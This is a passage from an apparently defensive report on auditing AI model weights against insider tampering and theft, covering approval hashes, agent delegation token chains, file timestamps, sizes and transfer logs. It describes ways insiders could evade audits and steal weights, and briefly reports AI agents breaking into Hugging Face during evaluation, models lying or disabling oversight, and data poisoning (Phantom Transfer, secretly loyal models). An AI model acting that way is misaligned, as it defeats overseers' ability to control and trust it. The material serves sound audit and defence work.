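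Every approver should sign the same hash. Suppose Brandt and a safety evaluator approve the model that job 48213 produced. Their approval should state the model's hash and the service it may be deployed to, along with the test results and intended behaviour that Banerjee and Aarne want logged. If Osei then retrains the model to fix a small fault, the hash changes and both must approve again. Koch would check the authorisation again just before the change takes effect, since the file or the policy may have changed while the request was queued.

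Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate at this point that allows, quarantines or blocks a model. If a model arrives without adequate evidence, the gate quarantines it until a person has looked at it. Their position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet, and they don't expect the gate to catch subtle backdoors.

Two signatures protect against one dishonest person only if the second signer checks what they are signing. Osei shouldn't count as an approver of Osei's own model, and approval from two people who both report to Osei adds little protection. An AI reviewer that starts from a blank context may be less likely to agree with earlier work, but Koch argues that this doesn't make it organisationally independent. Executives who can override the approval need separate controls. Adapters, configuration files and system prompts should require the same approval.

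### Research, emergencies and notebooks

Exploratory researchers can't list their jobs in advance. If every experiment needs its own approval, they will write "experiments on model M" in each request, and the records will be useless. It is better to approve the whole project and record its limits. For example, an approval might give a researcher eight accelerators for two weeks, read access to one checkpoint, and a folder from which nobody can promote anything. The researcher may run any code within those limits, but to release a result, they have to repeat the training as an ordinary job with a full record.

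The drawback is that the auditor learns almost nothing about the work inside the project. Eight accelerators running for two weeks provide 2,688 accelerator-hours, enough for twenty fine-tunes like the one in AW-310. The safeguards are the ban on promotion and the repeat run, so the repeat run must start from the approved checkpoint and data, not from a file the experiments produced.

Emergency repairs can't wait for approval either. If a disk fails at 2 a.m. and the service goes down, the engineer on call should be able to restore M's weights at once. The usual solution is an emergency credential that anyone on call can use. Using it alerts a second person, and it expires within an hour or so. The engineer writes the record afterwards and someone else reviews it the next day. The system should stamp the record with the time of writing, or an insider could hide an earlier change by recording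 a repair that never happened. A hash check can confirm a restored backup, but an emergency edit to a configuration file has no reference hash to match and needs a proper review.

Shared notebooks make it hard to tell who ran what. Five researchers may use one notebook server under one account, and a session may stay open for weeks. The saved notebook may also differ from the code that ran, because people run cells out of order, edit them and delete them. The simplest remedy is to keep credentials for important model files out of notebooks. Researchers can still draft code there, but any code that reads M's weights has to run through the scheduler under their own login, and the scheduler stores the exact code it received.

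### Agents that launch jobs through other agents

Suppose Osei asks a planning agent to improve M's answers about refunds. The planning agent asks a data agent to prepare the dataset, and the data agent asks a launch agent to submit the job. If the launch agent uses Osei's credentials, an auditor can't tell its actions from Osei's in the log. If it uses its own account, the log shows only the agent, which may work for forty researchers, and not who requested the job.

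The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been trying to adapt identity standards to AI agents. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task. NIST then published ten principles in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards don't fully meet every principle.

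A credential therefore has to carry the person's name as well as the agent's. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, can do this through *token exchange*. A token is a digital pass, usually short-lived, and an agent swaps its own for a new one when it delegates. In Osei's case it would work like this:

1. The planner receives a token that names Osei as the subject and the planner as the actor. The developer adds the record number, AW-310.
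2. When the planner delegates, the data agent receives a token with Osei still as the subject. The data agent is now the actor, and the planner appears inside that entry as the previous actor.
3. The launcher's token again names Osei, with the launcher as the actor and both earlier agents nested behind it.
4. The scheduler copies the whole chain into the job's record before it issues the job's credential.

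The standard allows this nesting, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over successive exchanges. Their draft proposes six ways to do so but is not yet a standard.

Recording the chain also doesn't limit the permissions passed along it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that authority should narrow at each step, but the OAuth mechanisms don't calculate or enforce the reduction. Without a further rule, the launcher could end up with all of Osei's permissions even though it only needs to submit one job. The rule is that *σᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *σᵢ*, where *σᵢ* is the set of actions that token *i* permits, so an agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but no others.

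*SentinelAgent* (2026) formally defines a chain of tokens that an auditor could check. The first token must come from a human user, the recipient of each token must be the issuer of the next, and each token must contain the hash of the one before. If someone alters an early token to name a different person, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next token, and the chain becomes invalid. *HDP* (2026) has each agent add a signed entry to a token that already contains the person's name and the scope of the authorisation, so any recipient can verify the entire chain.

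Each delegation adds little data. *AIP* (2026) measured 340 to 380 bytes per delegation, so Osei's chain would need little more than a kilobyte. In one test with several agents, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay. Adoption is the larger problem. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that mandatory narrowing and two-way signing have yet to reach production, and treats proof of who authorised an action three or four steps down the chain as unsolved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proof that a single unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it.

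A developer that controls its own scheduler does not have to rely entirely on the chain of tokens. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks an agent against the same versioned record of authority that governs human delegates, deducts the request from the agent's limits, and only then issues a single-use credential. For a training job, the scheduler would compare the launcher's request with AW-310 itself, and would reject a job with the wrong dataset even if its chain of tokens looked valid.

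The chain should also remain on record after the permission ends. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates delegation, a temporary right to act that the person can revoke early, from ownership, which ties the agent to a responsible human. The launcher's right to submit jobs ends at 20:00 on 4 March, but Osei remains responsible for what it submitted. If Osei leaves the company, another named person has to take over that responsibility.

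Knowing who launched an agent doesn't show that all its actions were authorised. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time, and a perfect chain of records would have led to whoever started the evaluation, who presumably hadn't asked for a break-in. An agent could log its own reasons for acting, but an auditor shouldn't rely much on them. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models lied about their actions or tried to disable oversight. They also observe that most insider-risk rules refer to "a person", so a developer that copies those rules may have no procedure for suspending an agent.

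### Harmful changes inside approved work

Suppose Osei adds a thousand poisoned conversations to refunds-7 a week before asking for approval. Brandt reads the purpose, glances at a few examples and approves. The record now contains the hash of the poisoned dataset. Job 48213 reads that file, runs the approved code, stays within its approved hours and writes to the right folder. Every field matches the record, and the training system signs an accurate account of the job.

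A more careful approver might not have helped. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given exact details of how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like, information Brandt would not have had.

The record does make the change easier to investigate later. If M starts to favour one supplier's refund policy, the auditor can find the exact dataset, who asked to use it and who approved the request. To keep the change out of the record, Osei would have to work outside the approved process and risk causing an unexplained event.

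## What timestamps, file sizes and byte counts show

Record AW-310 allowed job 48213 to run between 08:00 and 20:00 UTC on 4 March 2026 and to write to one folder. Suppose an auditor lists that folder in October and finds a 64-gigabyte file with a modification time of 13:41 on 4 March. The time is inside the approved window, and the size matches a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each. But the file's owner could have set that time manually, and a version of M that Osei fine-tuned on somebody else's machines would be the same size.

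Times and sizes are worth checking first because an auditor can collect them for millions of files without reading any weights. It is easier to use them to contradict an account of what happened than to confirm one. If the clocks are right, a checkpoint that existed before the job it is attributed to didn't come from that job, but one with a plausible date could still have come from somewhere else.

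### The times that one upload produces

Suppose job 48213 finishes saving its weights to a machine's own disk at 13:41. An upload program starts sending the file to S3 at 13:50 and finishes at 14:06, and CloudTrail delivers the log entry at 14:11. The auditor may then find six times for one set of weights:

| Time | Value | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Local file's content-modified time | 13:41 | The machine's clock, or the file's owner |
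| Local file's metadata-changed time | 13:41 | The machine's clock |
| Local file's last-read time | 13:50, if the system records it | The machine's clock, or the file's owner |
| Stored object's Last-Modified time | 13:50 | S3, from the start of the upload |
| Event time in CloudTrail | 14:06 | The clock of the AWS host that handled the last request |
| Log-arrival time | 14:11 | The clock of the system that receives the log |

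The *event time* is when the logged action happened, and the *log-arrival time* is when its entry reached the store that the auditor searches. The auditor needs the event time to decide whether an upload fell inside the approved window, and the arrival time to judge when a day's records are complete enough to audit. An audit of 4 March that runs at midnight will miss the day's last few entries, and possibly some much older ones. When AWS delivers a CloudTrail entry late or corrects it afterwards, it attaches the reason, which can be a delivery delay, a missing or wrong value in the original entry, or an outage at the service that should have reported the event.

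A late entry from a machine's own log deserves more suspicion. If an auditd entry reaches the central store nine hours after its event time, the machine may have been offline, but anyone with administrator rights on it could also have edited the entry in that time.

CloudTrail log files don't list events in any particular order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*, so the auditor has to sort them by event time before testing a sequence. Pairing CloudTrail entries with server access log entries by time is also unreliable, because CloudTrail uses the time a request ended and the server access log uses the time it arrived. Both logs have a field for the identifier that the service generates for each request, and pairing entries by that identifier is safer. If it is missing, the auditor can take the request's arrival time from the server access log,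 add the duration recorded there in milliseconds, and look for a CloudTrail entry close to the resulting time.

### File times on Linux

Linux keeps up to four times for each file, which Debian's *inode(7)*, a page of the system manual, defines:

- Writing to the file updates the content-modified time (mtime).
- Writing also updates the metadata-changed time (ctime), and so does a change of owner, permissions or number of names.
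- Reading the file may update the last-read time (atime).
- The creation time (btime) stays fixed once the file exists, but the manual warns that most Linux file systems don't support it.

Most directory listings show the content-modified time, which is weak evidence because people can change it. According to the manual page *utimensat(2)*, a file's owner or a privileged program can set the content-modified and last-read times to any value, while an account with only write permission can set them only to the current time. On a cluster where one service account owns every checkpoint, anyone who can act as that account can backdate any of them.

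The same operation sets the metadata-changed time to the current time, and the caller can't choose another value. Suppose Osei overwrites the weights at 02:10 on 12 April and then sets the content-modified time back to 13:41 on 4 March. A directory listing shows the March time, but the metadata-changed time is 02:10 on 12 April. The auditor should look for files where the metadata-changed time is much later than the content-modified time. Many files will match, because restoring a backup with its original times or correcting a file's permissions produces the same gap. The metadata-changed time gives the auditor a moment to look up in the other logs, but it doesn't show what happened then.

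An administrator can falsify the metadata-changed time too, for example by setting the machine's clock back before making the change. Marking the files immutable helps protect released weights. Linux then blocks changes to their contents and timestamps until someone removes the mark, which requires a privilege that ordinary research accounts shouldn't have.

Someone can also replace a file without writing to it, by preparing an altered file elsewhere on the same disk and renaming it over the original. The altered file keeps its own content-modified time, which may be weeks old without any backdating. Two other values can expose the replacement. The directory's content-modified time changes when someone adds or removes a file, and every file has an *inode number* that is unique within its file system. If the auditor kept last week's inode numbers, a different number at the same path shows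 that the path now leads to another file. Many legitimate programs also save by writing a new file and renaming it, so the auditor should learn which ones do before treating a replacement as unusual.

### Why the last-read time is unreliable

Linux often leaves a file's last-read time unchanged after a read, so it is an unreliable guide to who might have copied a model. Updating the time after every read would require a disk write each time. To reduce these writes, the Linux kernel has used a setting called relatime by default since version 2.6.30, released in 2009, as *Improve Linux system performance with noatime* explains. According to Red Hat's *Relatime Drive Access Optimization*, the system then updates the last-read time only if someone has modified the file since the previous update, or if the previous update is more than a day old.

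Suppose nobody has modified M's released weights since January. An evaluation program reads them at 09:00 on Monday, which sets the last-read time to 09:00. Osei copies them at 14:00, but the last-read time doesn't change. On Friday the auditor sees that it is still 09:00 on Monday. Any ordinary read after 09:00 on Tuesday would have updated it, so the most recent ordinary read happened in the 24 hours from 09:00 on Monday. The auditor can't tell how many reads there were or who made them.

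Even that conclusion fails in several cases. Administrators can switch off last-read times for a whole disk, and a program on Linux can open a file with an option that leaves the time unchanged. According to Debian's manual, *memory mapping* may or may not update the time. In memory mapping, a program treats a file as if it were already in memory, and the operating system fetches pieces as needed. Programs commonly load model weights this way, so a serving machine might load M every night without changing its last-read time. An auditor who needs to know about reads should use auditd or the storage log.

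### Times in an object store

Only S3 can set an object's Last-Modified time and size, according to AWS's *Working with object metadata*, so they are stronger evidence than a Linux file's times. Customers can attach their own labels at upload, such as an "original training date", but a label is only the uploader's claim. Changing a label later requires copying the object, so correcting a typo can give a year-old checkpoint a new Last-Modified time.

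Programs upload a file as large as M in parts, and AWS sets the Last-Modified time of an object uploaded this way to when the upload started. In the example above, S3 shows 13:50, although the object didn't exist until 14:06.

A sixteen-minute difference rarely matters, but an upload can stay open for much longer. AWS dates an object from the start of its upload, so an insider could start an upload on 4 March inside the approved window, send the altered parts and complete it on 12 April, and the object's date would still be 4 March. CloudTrail would record the start and the completion as separate events if the developer logs writes. The auditor should therefore treat the time of the completion event as the time the new weights were created. A rule that cancels unfinished uploads after a day or two would remove most of the difference between the two dates.

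Whether copying an S3 object changes its Last-Modified date depends on the method. In *Is there a way to not change an S3 object's Last-Modified date*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, a user reported that copying objects with S3's batch tool had changed each date to the time of the copy. One reply said that replication, S3's automatic copying between buckets, keeps the original date. Old checkpoints may therefore look newly written after a batch migration, and a replicated object may look older than the bucket it is in.

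Software faults have also caused some storage systems to report wrong times. NetApp's *CONTAP-405082* describes a fault in its S3-compatible storage, where a bucket listing could show a different Last-Modified time from the one returned by a request for the object itself. Programs then treated unchanged objects as changed. The fault affected objects uploaded in parts, as model weights usually are. An auditor who sees an unexpected time in a listing should check the object's own record before raising an alarm.

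### Testing the order of events

A legitimate model goes through approval, training, evaluation and promotion in a fixed order. The auditor can turn this order into rules and run them on every model:

1. The approver signs before the job starts.
2. The input files reach their final form before the approver signs.
3. The job reads its inputs after it starts and before it writes its first checkpoint.
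4. Each checkpoint write happens after the job starts and before it ends, with an allowance for slow uploads.
5. The evaluation starts after the last write to the weights and ends before anyone approves the promotion.
6. Nobody writes to the weights after the evaluation starts.
7. The promotion follows its approval, and serving machines read the new file only after the promotion.

Rule 6 detects when someone lets the evaluators test an honest model and then replaces it. If the evaluation ran from 15:00 to 17:00 and the promotion was at 18:00, a write at 17:30 means nobody has tested the file now in service. The write could be harmless, such as a conversion to a faster format, but the evaluators should still test the result.

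Rule 2 would have passed the poisoned dataset that Osei prepared a week before asking for approval. It would catch an edit to refunds-7 made between Brandt's signature and the start of the job, but comparing the dataset's hash with the one in AW-310 is more reliable.

Auditors can also check whether a job took as long as expected. On 64 accelerators, job 48213 should take about two hours and five minutes, so the times fit if it started at 11:32 and finished saving at 13:41. If the final weights appeared at 11:44, only 12 minutes after it started, the job might have stopped early or resumed from a previous attempt, or someone might have copied finished weights into its output folder.

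Checkpoints that a job saves at regular intervals allow a finer test. Suppose a job that saves every 30 minutes writes checkpoints at 12:02, 12:32 and 13:24. The third is 22 minutes late. Machines fail during training, and the scheduler's record may show a restart. But an insider can also use a restart to change the settings of an approved run, so the auditor should compare the exact command and code version before and after the gap.

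### Clock errors and time zones

These rules compare times from different clocks. If clock A can be wrong by up to *εA* seconds in either direction and clock B by up to *εB*, the auditor can conclude that event A came before event B only when

*tB* − *tA* > *εA* + *εB*

where *tA* and *tB* are the recorded times. Suppose the scheduler's clock and the storage system's clock may each be two seconds off. A checkpoint dated three seconds before its job's start isn't a contradiction, because the difference is under four seconds. One dated forty minutes before the start needs another explanation.

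Machines usually correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol, which compares them with reference clocks over the network. AWS says its services generally do this. If the correction fails on a cluster machine, its clock will drift. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 1.7 seconds a day, or about 52 seconds in a month, which is enough to reverse the apparent order of many events in a log.

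The auditor can measure each machine's clock error by running a small test job on it. Every hour, the job writes a file to S3 and records the machine's own time for the write. Comparing that with S3's time for the same write gives the difference between the clocks, plus a short network delay. If machine 17 is consistently 52 seconds fast, the auditor can subtract 52 seconds from its times. If one machine's clock suddenly jumps by several hours and then returns to normal, someone may have changed it deliberately.

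Time zone errors are bigger but easier to recognise, because they are usually a whole number of hours. CloudTrail uses UTC, and Linux stores file times as seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. But a program may display those times in local time, and some logs don't state the zone. Job 48213 started at 11:32 UTC, which was 03:32 in California, so comparing times without converting them would put the job well outside its approved hours.

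The offset also changes during the year. California moved its clocks forward on 8 March 2026, four days after the job, so subtracting eight hours from UTC gives the wrong local time from that date. In November the clocks go back and the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 happens twice, so each local time in that hour could refer to two different moments. The remedy is to store every log in UTC and keep the original text of each entry, so a later auditor can correct a bad conversion.

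Delayed uploads are another common reason for a broken rule. Training programs often save checkpoints to a fast local disk and have another program upload them, so that the accelerators don't have to wait. If the network fails, a checkpoint may appear in S3 a day after its job ended. The local file's timestamps and the upload program's log should account for the delay, unless the scheduler has already given the machine to another job and erased its disk.

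### Calculating the size of a model file

A file of weights is almost entirely a list of numbers, so its size depends on how many there are and how many bytes each occupies:

size ≈ *P* × *b* + *h*

Here *P* is the number of parameters (weights), *b* is the number of bytes per parameter, and *h* is the size of the header, which describes the file's contents. If a file mixes number formats, the auditor calculates *P* × *b* for each format and adds the results.

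The auditor can check the size of a file to the byte if it is in safetensors, a common format for model weights. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies the layout. The file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of the header, *N*. The header then lists each *tensor* (a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix) with its number format, shape, and start and end positions. The numbers fill the rest of the file without gaps. If *E* is the last end position in the header, the file should contain exactly 8 + *N* + *E* bytes. A smaller file is incomplete, and a larger one contains data that the format doesn't allow.

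The auditor can do this check without downloading the weights. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* provides code that requests the first 8 bytes of a remote file, calculates the header's length from them and then requests only the header. It also gives parameter counts for several public models. BLOOM has 176,247,271,424 parameters in a two-byte format, so its weights should fill about 352.5 gigabytes. GPT-NeoX-20B mixes formats, with 20,554,568,208 two-byte numbers and 184,549,376 one-byte numbers, which come to about 41.3 gigabytes.

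A file's header is a more reliable guide to its expected size than the model's advertised parameter count. People usually describe the smallest GPT-2 model as having 124 million parameters, but its safetensors file contains 137,022,720 numbers. The extra 12.6 million are fixed tables, one for each of the model's 12 layers, that determine which earlier words each word can refer to. At four bytes each, these numbers add 50 megabytes. An auditor who calculated the file size from the advertised parameter count would find a 10% discrepancy and might suspect an added component.

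For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives these sizes, leaving out the header:

| What the file contains | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bytes | 70 billion × 4 | 280 GB |
| Weights at 2 bytes | 70 billion × 2 | 140 GB |
| Weights at 1 byte | 70 billion × 1 | 70 GB |
| Weights at half a byte | 70 billion × 0.5 | 35 GB |
| Full training state | 70 billion × 14 | 980 GB |

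The training state is what a job needs to resume after a crash. A common arrangement stores 14 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight that the model computes with. Four hold a more precise master copy, because many training updates are so small that rounding to two bytes would erase them. The other eight hold two four-byte running averages kept by the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight. Other training programs store more or less, so the auditor should find out the figure for the program in use.

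The size of a read can help the auditor interpret it. A job that resumes training has to read the whole 980-gigabyte training state, while someone who wants to run the model or start a new fine-tune needs only the 140 gigabytes of weights.

Mismatched units cause many false discrepancies. Some tools report sizes in gigabytes of 1,000,000,000 bytes and others in gibibytes of 1,073,741,824 bytes, and both kinds may print "G" after the number. The same file can therefore appear as 140G in one log and 130.4G in another. Storing sizes in bytes avoids the problem.

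### The size of an adapter

The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is small because it stores a change to a large matrix as two thin matrices whose product is that change. Suppose *W* is an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix. The adapter contains an 8,192 × 16 matrix *B* and a 16 × 8,192 matrix *A*, and the adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*, usually with a scaling factor on *BA*. This adapter's *rank* is 16, and a higher rank would allow a more complicated change and make the file larger.

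Each pair of thin matrices has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers. If the adapter changes two weight matrices in each of the model's 80 layers, it has 160 pairs, or 41,943,040 numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter is 84 megabytes, about 0.06% of the 140-gigabyte model, so a search for unusually large new files would miss it.

An engineer can merge the adapter into the model by calculating *BA* and adding it to *W*. *BA* has the same 8,192 × 8,192 shape as *W*, so the merged model is still 140 gigabytes, even though 160 of its matrices have changed. Once the engineer deletes the separate 84-megabyte adapter file, neither the model's size nor the contents of its folder show that an adapter existed. The evidence is then in the log, which records a small write, a read of both files, a full-size write and a deletion.

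While the adapter file exists, the auditor can compare its header with the approved job's settings before anyone loads the adapter. The tensor shapes in the header show the adapter's rank, and the tensor names normally show which of the model's matrices it changes.

### What a change in size reveals

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number or how many bytes each one takes. An approved fine-tune, a secret one and the original therefore have the same size, apart from small differences in the header, so an auditor can infer almost nothing from an unchanged size about whether someone altered a model. For example, Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models would pass a size check against the versions of Qwen they started from.

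Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain a change in file size. If a 140-gigabyte file shrinks to 70 gigabytes, someone has probably converted it to a one-byte format, and the header will confirm this. Files converted to smaller formats can be slightly larger than the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight, because many of these formats also store scaling factors. At half a byte per weight, the same model's weights would take up 35 gigabytes, and one two-byte scaling factor for every 64 weights would add 2.2 gigabytes. Converting between formats of the same width, such as the two-byte formats F16 and BF16, changes the stored values but not the file size, so the conversion shows up only in the header.

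A model file can also grow slightly because developers added a token to the tokenizer, for instance to mark the start of a user's turn. In a model whose internal width is 8,192, a new token usually needs one row of 8,192 numbers in the table that represents incoming text and another in the table that scores possible output. At two bytes per number, the two rows add 32,768 bytes. If a released 140-gigabyte model grows by exactly that amount, the auditor should ask who added a token and what it is for.

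The header's size can vary without any change to the model. The safetensors format allows spaces at the end of the header and a section for free text, so a new version of the saving program might add a few bytes. An insider could also use those spaces to make an altered file exactly the same size as the original. The library limits headers to 100 megabytes, so an unexplained difference larger than that must involve something else, such as an extra tensor.

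A file can also have the right length but be missing data. Linux records a file's length separately from the number of disk blocks it occupies. According to Debian's manual, it counts those blocks in units of 512 bytes. If a copying program sets the file to its full length and then crashes before writing all the data, the unwritten part takes up no space and reads as zeros. A 140-gigabyte file should occupy about 273 million blocks. If a copy has the right length but only 176 million blocks, about 50 gigabytes may be missing. File systems that compress data can also lower the block count, so the auditor needs to know whether compression is in use.

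*Sharding*, which splits a model over several files, makes individual file sizes less useful. Saving a 140-gigabyte model as 15 files instead of 30 doubles the size of each file and leaves the total almost the same. Training jobs may save one file per accelerator, so a job on 64 accelerators would split a 980-gigabyte state into files of about 15.3 gigabytes. The auditor should add up all the files in one version before applying the formula. If an insider replaces one shard with an altered one, neither the shard's size nor the total will change.

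The auditor needs the earlier size to notice any of these differences. A server access log records it for objects that someone has requested. The optional S3 Metadata feature also keeps read-only tables of each object's properties and updates them as objects change. For files on ordinary disks, a nightly list of paths, sizes in bytes, inode numbers and modification times would take very little space.

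### Bytes transferred

A file's stored size is how much data it contains, which can differ widely from the bytes transferred in one request. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* gives sample values of 2,662,992 bytes sent and an object size of 3,462,992 bytes. A request with those values would have delivered about 77% of the object. The connection may have broken, or the program may have asked for only part of the file. The status code usually shows which happened, because web servers answer a successful request for part of a file with code 206 instead of 200.

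To measure an upload, an auditor needs the number of bytes S3 received. The server access log counts only the bytes S3 sends back, which for an upload is little more than a confirmation. CloudTrail can record bytes both received and sent. A sample entry from AWS for a read shows 0 bytes in and 28,441 bytes out.

Programs often fetch large files in pieces, so the auditor should add up the bytes that an identity received from a file and divide the total by the file's size. If the ratio is well below 1, the identity can't have obtained the whole file through those requests. If it is 1 or more, the identity could have, but fetching the same half twice would also give a ratio of 1. The fields that AWS lists for the server access log don't include which bytes each request covered, so the log often can't show whether the identity obtained the whole file.

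The normal ratio depends heavily on how the training program loads a model. Suppose job 48213 runs on eight machines with eight accelerators each, and M's weights are 64 gigabytes:

- If each accelerator's program reads only the part it needs, the job reads 64 gigabytes in total.
- If each machine downloads one full copy, it reads 512 gigabytes.
- If every accelerator's program fetches the full file, it reads 4,096 gigabytes.

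The same approved job can produce very different amounts of read traffic, depending on how the code loads the model. The safetensors format makes partial loading easy, and Hugging Face reports that using it cut the time to load BLOOM onto eight accelerators from ten minutes to 45 seconds. A team that switches to partial loading could reduce its read traffic 64-fold without changing its work, so the auditor needs a new baseline after changes to the loading code.

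An insider can copy a model in small reads without ever triggering a daily alert set at half the model's size. Someone who takes 7 gigabytes a day from a 140-gigabyte model has all of it in 20 days, and two people working together need only ten. The auditor should also add up reads over several weeks, and across accounts that the same person can use. Many legitimate programs will also have high totals, so the totals are more useful for choosing which accounts to examine than as an alarm.

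S3 can copy an object to another bucket internally, without sending its contents to the person who requested the copy. The log then shows a copy operation and a new 140-gigabyte object, but hardly any bytes in or out. Searching only for large downloads would miss the copy, so the auditor has to include copy operations whatever their byte counts.

*Deduplication* has a similar effect on disk space. A storage system that deduplicates keeps one physical copy of any data that appears more than once. Copying a 140-gigabyte model on such a system adds 140 gigabytes to the listed total but very little to the space in use, so a capacity chart won't reveal the copy. A fine-tuned version usually takes up more new space than an exact copy, because fine-tuning changes values throughout the file. Some upload tools also skip data that the store already holds, so the store may receive far fewer bytes than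 the size of the new object.

Compression matters most when someone sends weights out of the company. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink weights 16-fold to 100-fold if they accept expensive retraining afterwards. Their main tests, however, used models of only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At those ratios, a 140-gigabyte model would shrink to between 8.75 and 1.4 gigabytes. The thief still has to read the full weights before compressing them, so the storage log should show a full-size read even when the outgoing transfer is small.

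Byte counts and durations together can expose a misleading log entry. A 10-gigabit-per-second network connection carries at most 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a machine using one needs at least 112 seconds to receive a 140-gigabyte model. If the log shows one identity receiving the whole model in 30 seconds, several machines were probably using its credentials at once. This is routine for a distributed training job, but it shouldn't happen with a researcher's laptop account.

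### Combining the signals

Byte counts from around the time of the 64-gigabyte write to M's released weights at 2:10 a.m. can narrow down the explanations. A restored backup should come with a 64-gigabyte read from backup storage. A conversion that keeps two-byte numbers should come with a read of M and little or no accelerator use. A fine-tune on the company's own machines should come with reads of M and a dataset, and a period of heavy accelerator load. If there was no large read anywhere before the write, the weights may have come from outside. None of these patterns is proof, because local copies and caches can hide the reads.

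The table gives combinations that an auditor is likely to meet, for a model with 140 gigabytes of weights.

| What the auditor finds | Innocent causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint dated before its job started | Copy that kept an old time; wrong time zone; clock error | The storage event for the write, and the offset between the two clocks |
| Metadata-changed time weeks after content-modified time | Restored backup; corrected permissions | auditd entries around the metadata-changed time |
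| Same path and size, different inode number | Program that saves by renaming; restored backup | Hash against the registry, and the directory's modification time |
| New Last-Modified time, same size | Batch copy; edited label; repeated upload | Hash, and the type of operation in the storage log |
| Upload that started in the approved window and ended long after it | Network failure; interrupted upload | Who completed the upload, and the times of the local file |
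| Write between evaluation and promotion | Format conversion; repeated upload | Hash of the file that the evaluators tested |
| Size falls from 140 to 70 GB | Conversion to one-byte weights | Number formats in the header, and the record for the conversion |
| Full-size read, accelerator load, then an 84 MB write | Approved adapter training | Authorised-work record, adapter's header, and later edits to the configuration |
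| 84 MB file disappears after a 140 GB write | Routine merge and clean-up | Record that approved the merge, and the adapter's training job |
| Small reads that add up to 140 GB over weeks | Partial loading; repeated evaluations | Scheduled jobs for each read, and totals for related accounts |
| New 140 GB object, almost no bytes transferred | Internal copy for backup or migration | Who requested the copy, and who can read the destination |
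| Promotion, but no serving machine reads the new file | Local copy already in place; delayed restart | Hash of each machine's local copy, and the start-up settings that Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring |

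## Matching activity to authorised work: a worked audit

Job 48213 left entries in the storage log, the scheduler's records and the approval system, and each identifies Osei and the files differently. The auditor has to join these entries before deciding whether record AW-310 covers a particular write. An audit does this for every write in a period. It sets aside the writes that an approved job or a routine service accounts for, and a person examines the rest. The same procedure works for reads of released weights.

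### Making names and times comparable

Osei might appear as "josei" in a Linux log, as an email address in the registry and as the role session "ft-48213" in CloudTrail. The auditor needs a table that maps every such name to one person or agent, with start and end dates for each mapping.

Auditors can also use personnel data. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes hospital software that combines personnel data with the log of who opened which patient's record, to find staff who looked up a co-worker, relative or neighbour. An AI developer could use the same kind of data to find an account that is still active after its owner left, a write made while the account's owner was on holiday, or an approver who reports to the person whose job they approved.

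For an AI agent, the auditor follows the chain of tokens back to the person who launched the first agent, and records the names of both the agent and that person. If several people share an account and nothing shows which of them used it, the auditor should enter "unknown" in the table, because filling in the usual user would make the use of a stolen credential look normal.

The auditor then converts all times to UTC, subtracts each machine's measured clock error, and treats the time an upload finished as the time of the write.

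### Linking a person to a promotion

Five links connect a person to the model that customers use:

| Link | What joins the entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person to session | Login name, or an agent's chain of tokens | Sign-in log |
| Session to job | Session identifier saved at submission | Scheduler |
| Job to stored file | Job number in the credential's session name | Storage log |
| Stored file to model version | Hash | Registry |
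| Model version to promotion | Version name and hash | Registry log and approval |

Osei signed in and submitted job 48213, which the scheduler started at 11:32. An upload using a credential with 48213 in its session name finished at 14:06. The uploaded file's hash matches the one in the registry entry for M version 4, which Brandt and the safety evaluator signed when they approved the promotion. The auditor can use the hash that the training system saved when the job ended instead of recomputing it, which would be slow for thousands of large files every night.

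Identifiers and hashes are much safer for joining log entries than file names or closeness in time. Sometimes the auditor has only the machine and the time to go on, for example when several jobs use the shared `trainer` account. If only one job was running on the machine, the auditor can accept the link but should label it as weak. If two jobs were running and only one had approval, the program should leave the write unmatched, because an insider could run a private job alongside an approved one to make the private job's writes look approved.

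### The matching rule

A write matches a record only if it meets every condition. In pseudocode, with *c* as the allowance for clock error and *u* as the allowance for slow uploads:

```
for each write W in the audited period:
    failed = empty list
    job = find_job(W)
    R = authorised_record(job)

    if job is missing or ambiguous:
        add "job" to failed
    else if R is missing:
        add "record" to failed
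    else:
        if R.approved_at is after job.start:   add "approval time"
        if job.person is not named in R:       add "identity"
        if job.code or job.inputs differ from R: add "code or inputs"
        if W.path is outside R.output_folder:  add "location"
        if W.time is before job.start - c
           or after job.end + u:               add "time"

    if failed is empty:             label W "matched to R"
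    else if routine_check(W) passes: label W "routine"
    else:                           put W on the list with failed
```

The program keeps the list of failed conditions to help whoever reads the results decide what to look at first. A write that fails only the approval-time condition probably has late paperwork. A write that fails the job condition has no link to any approved work, so it needs attention sooner.

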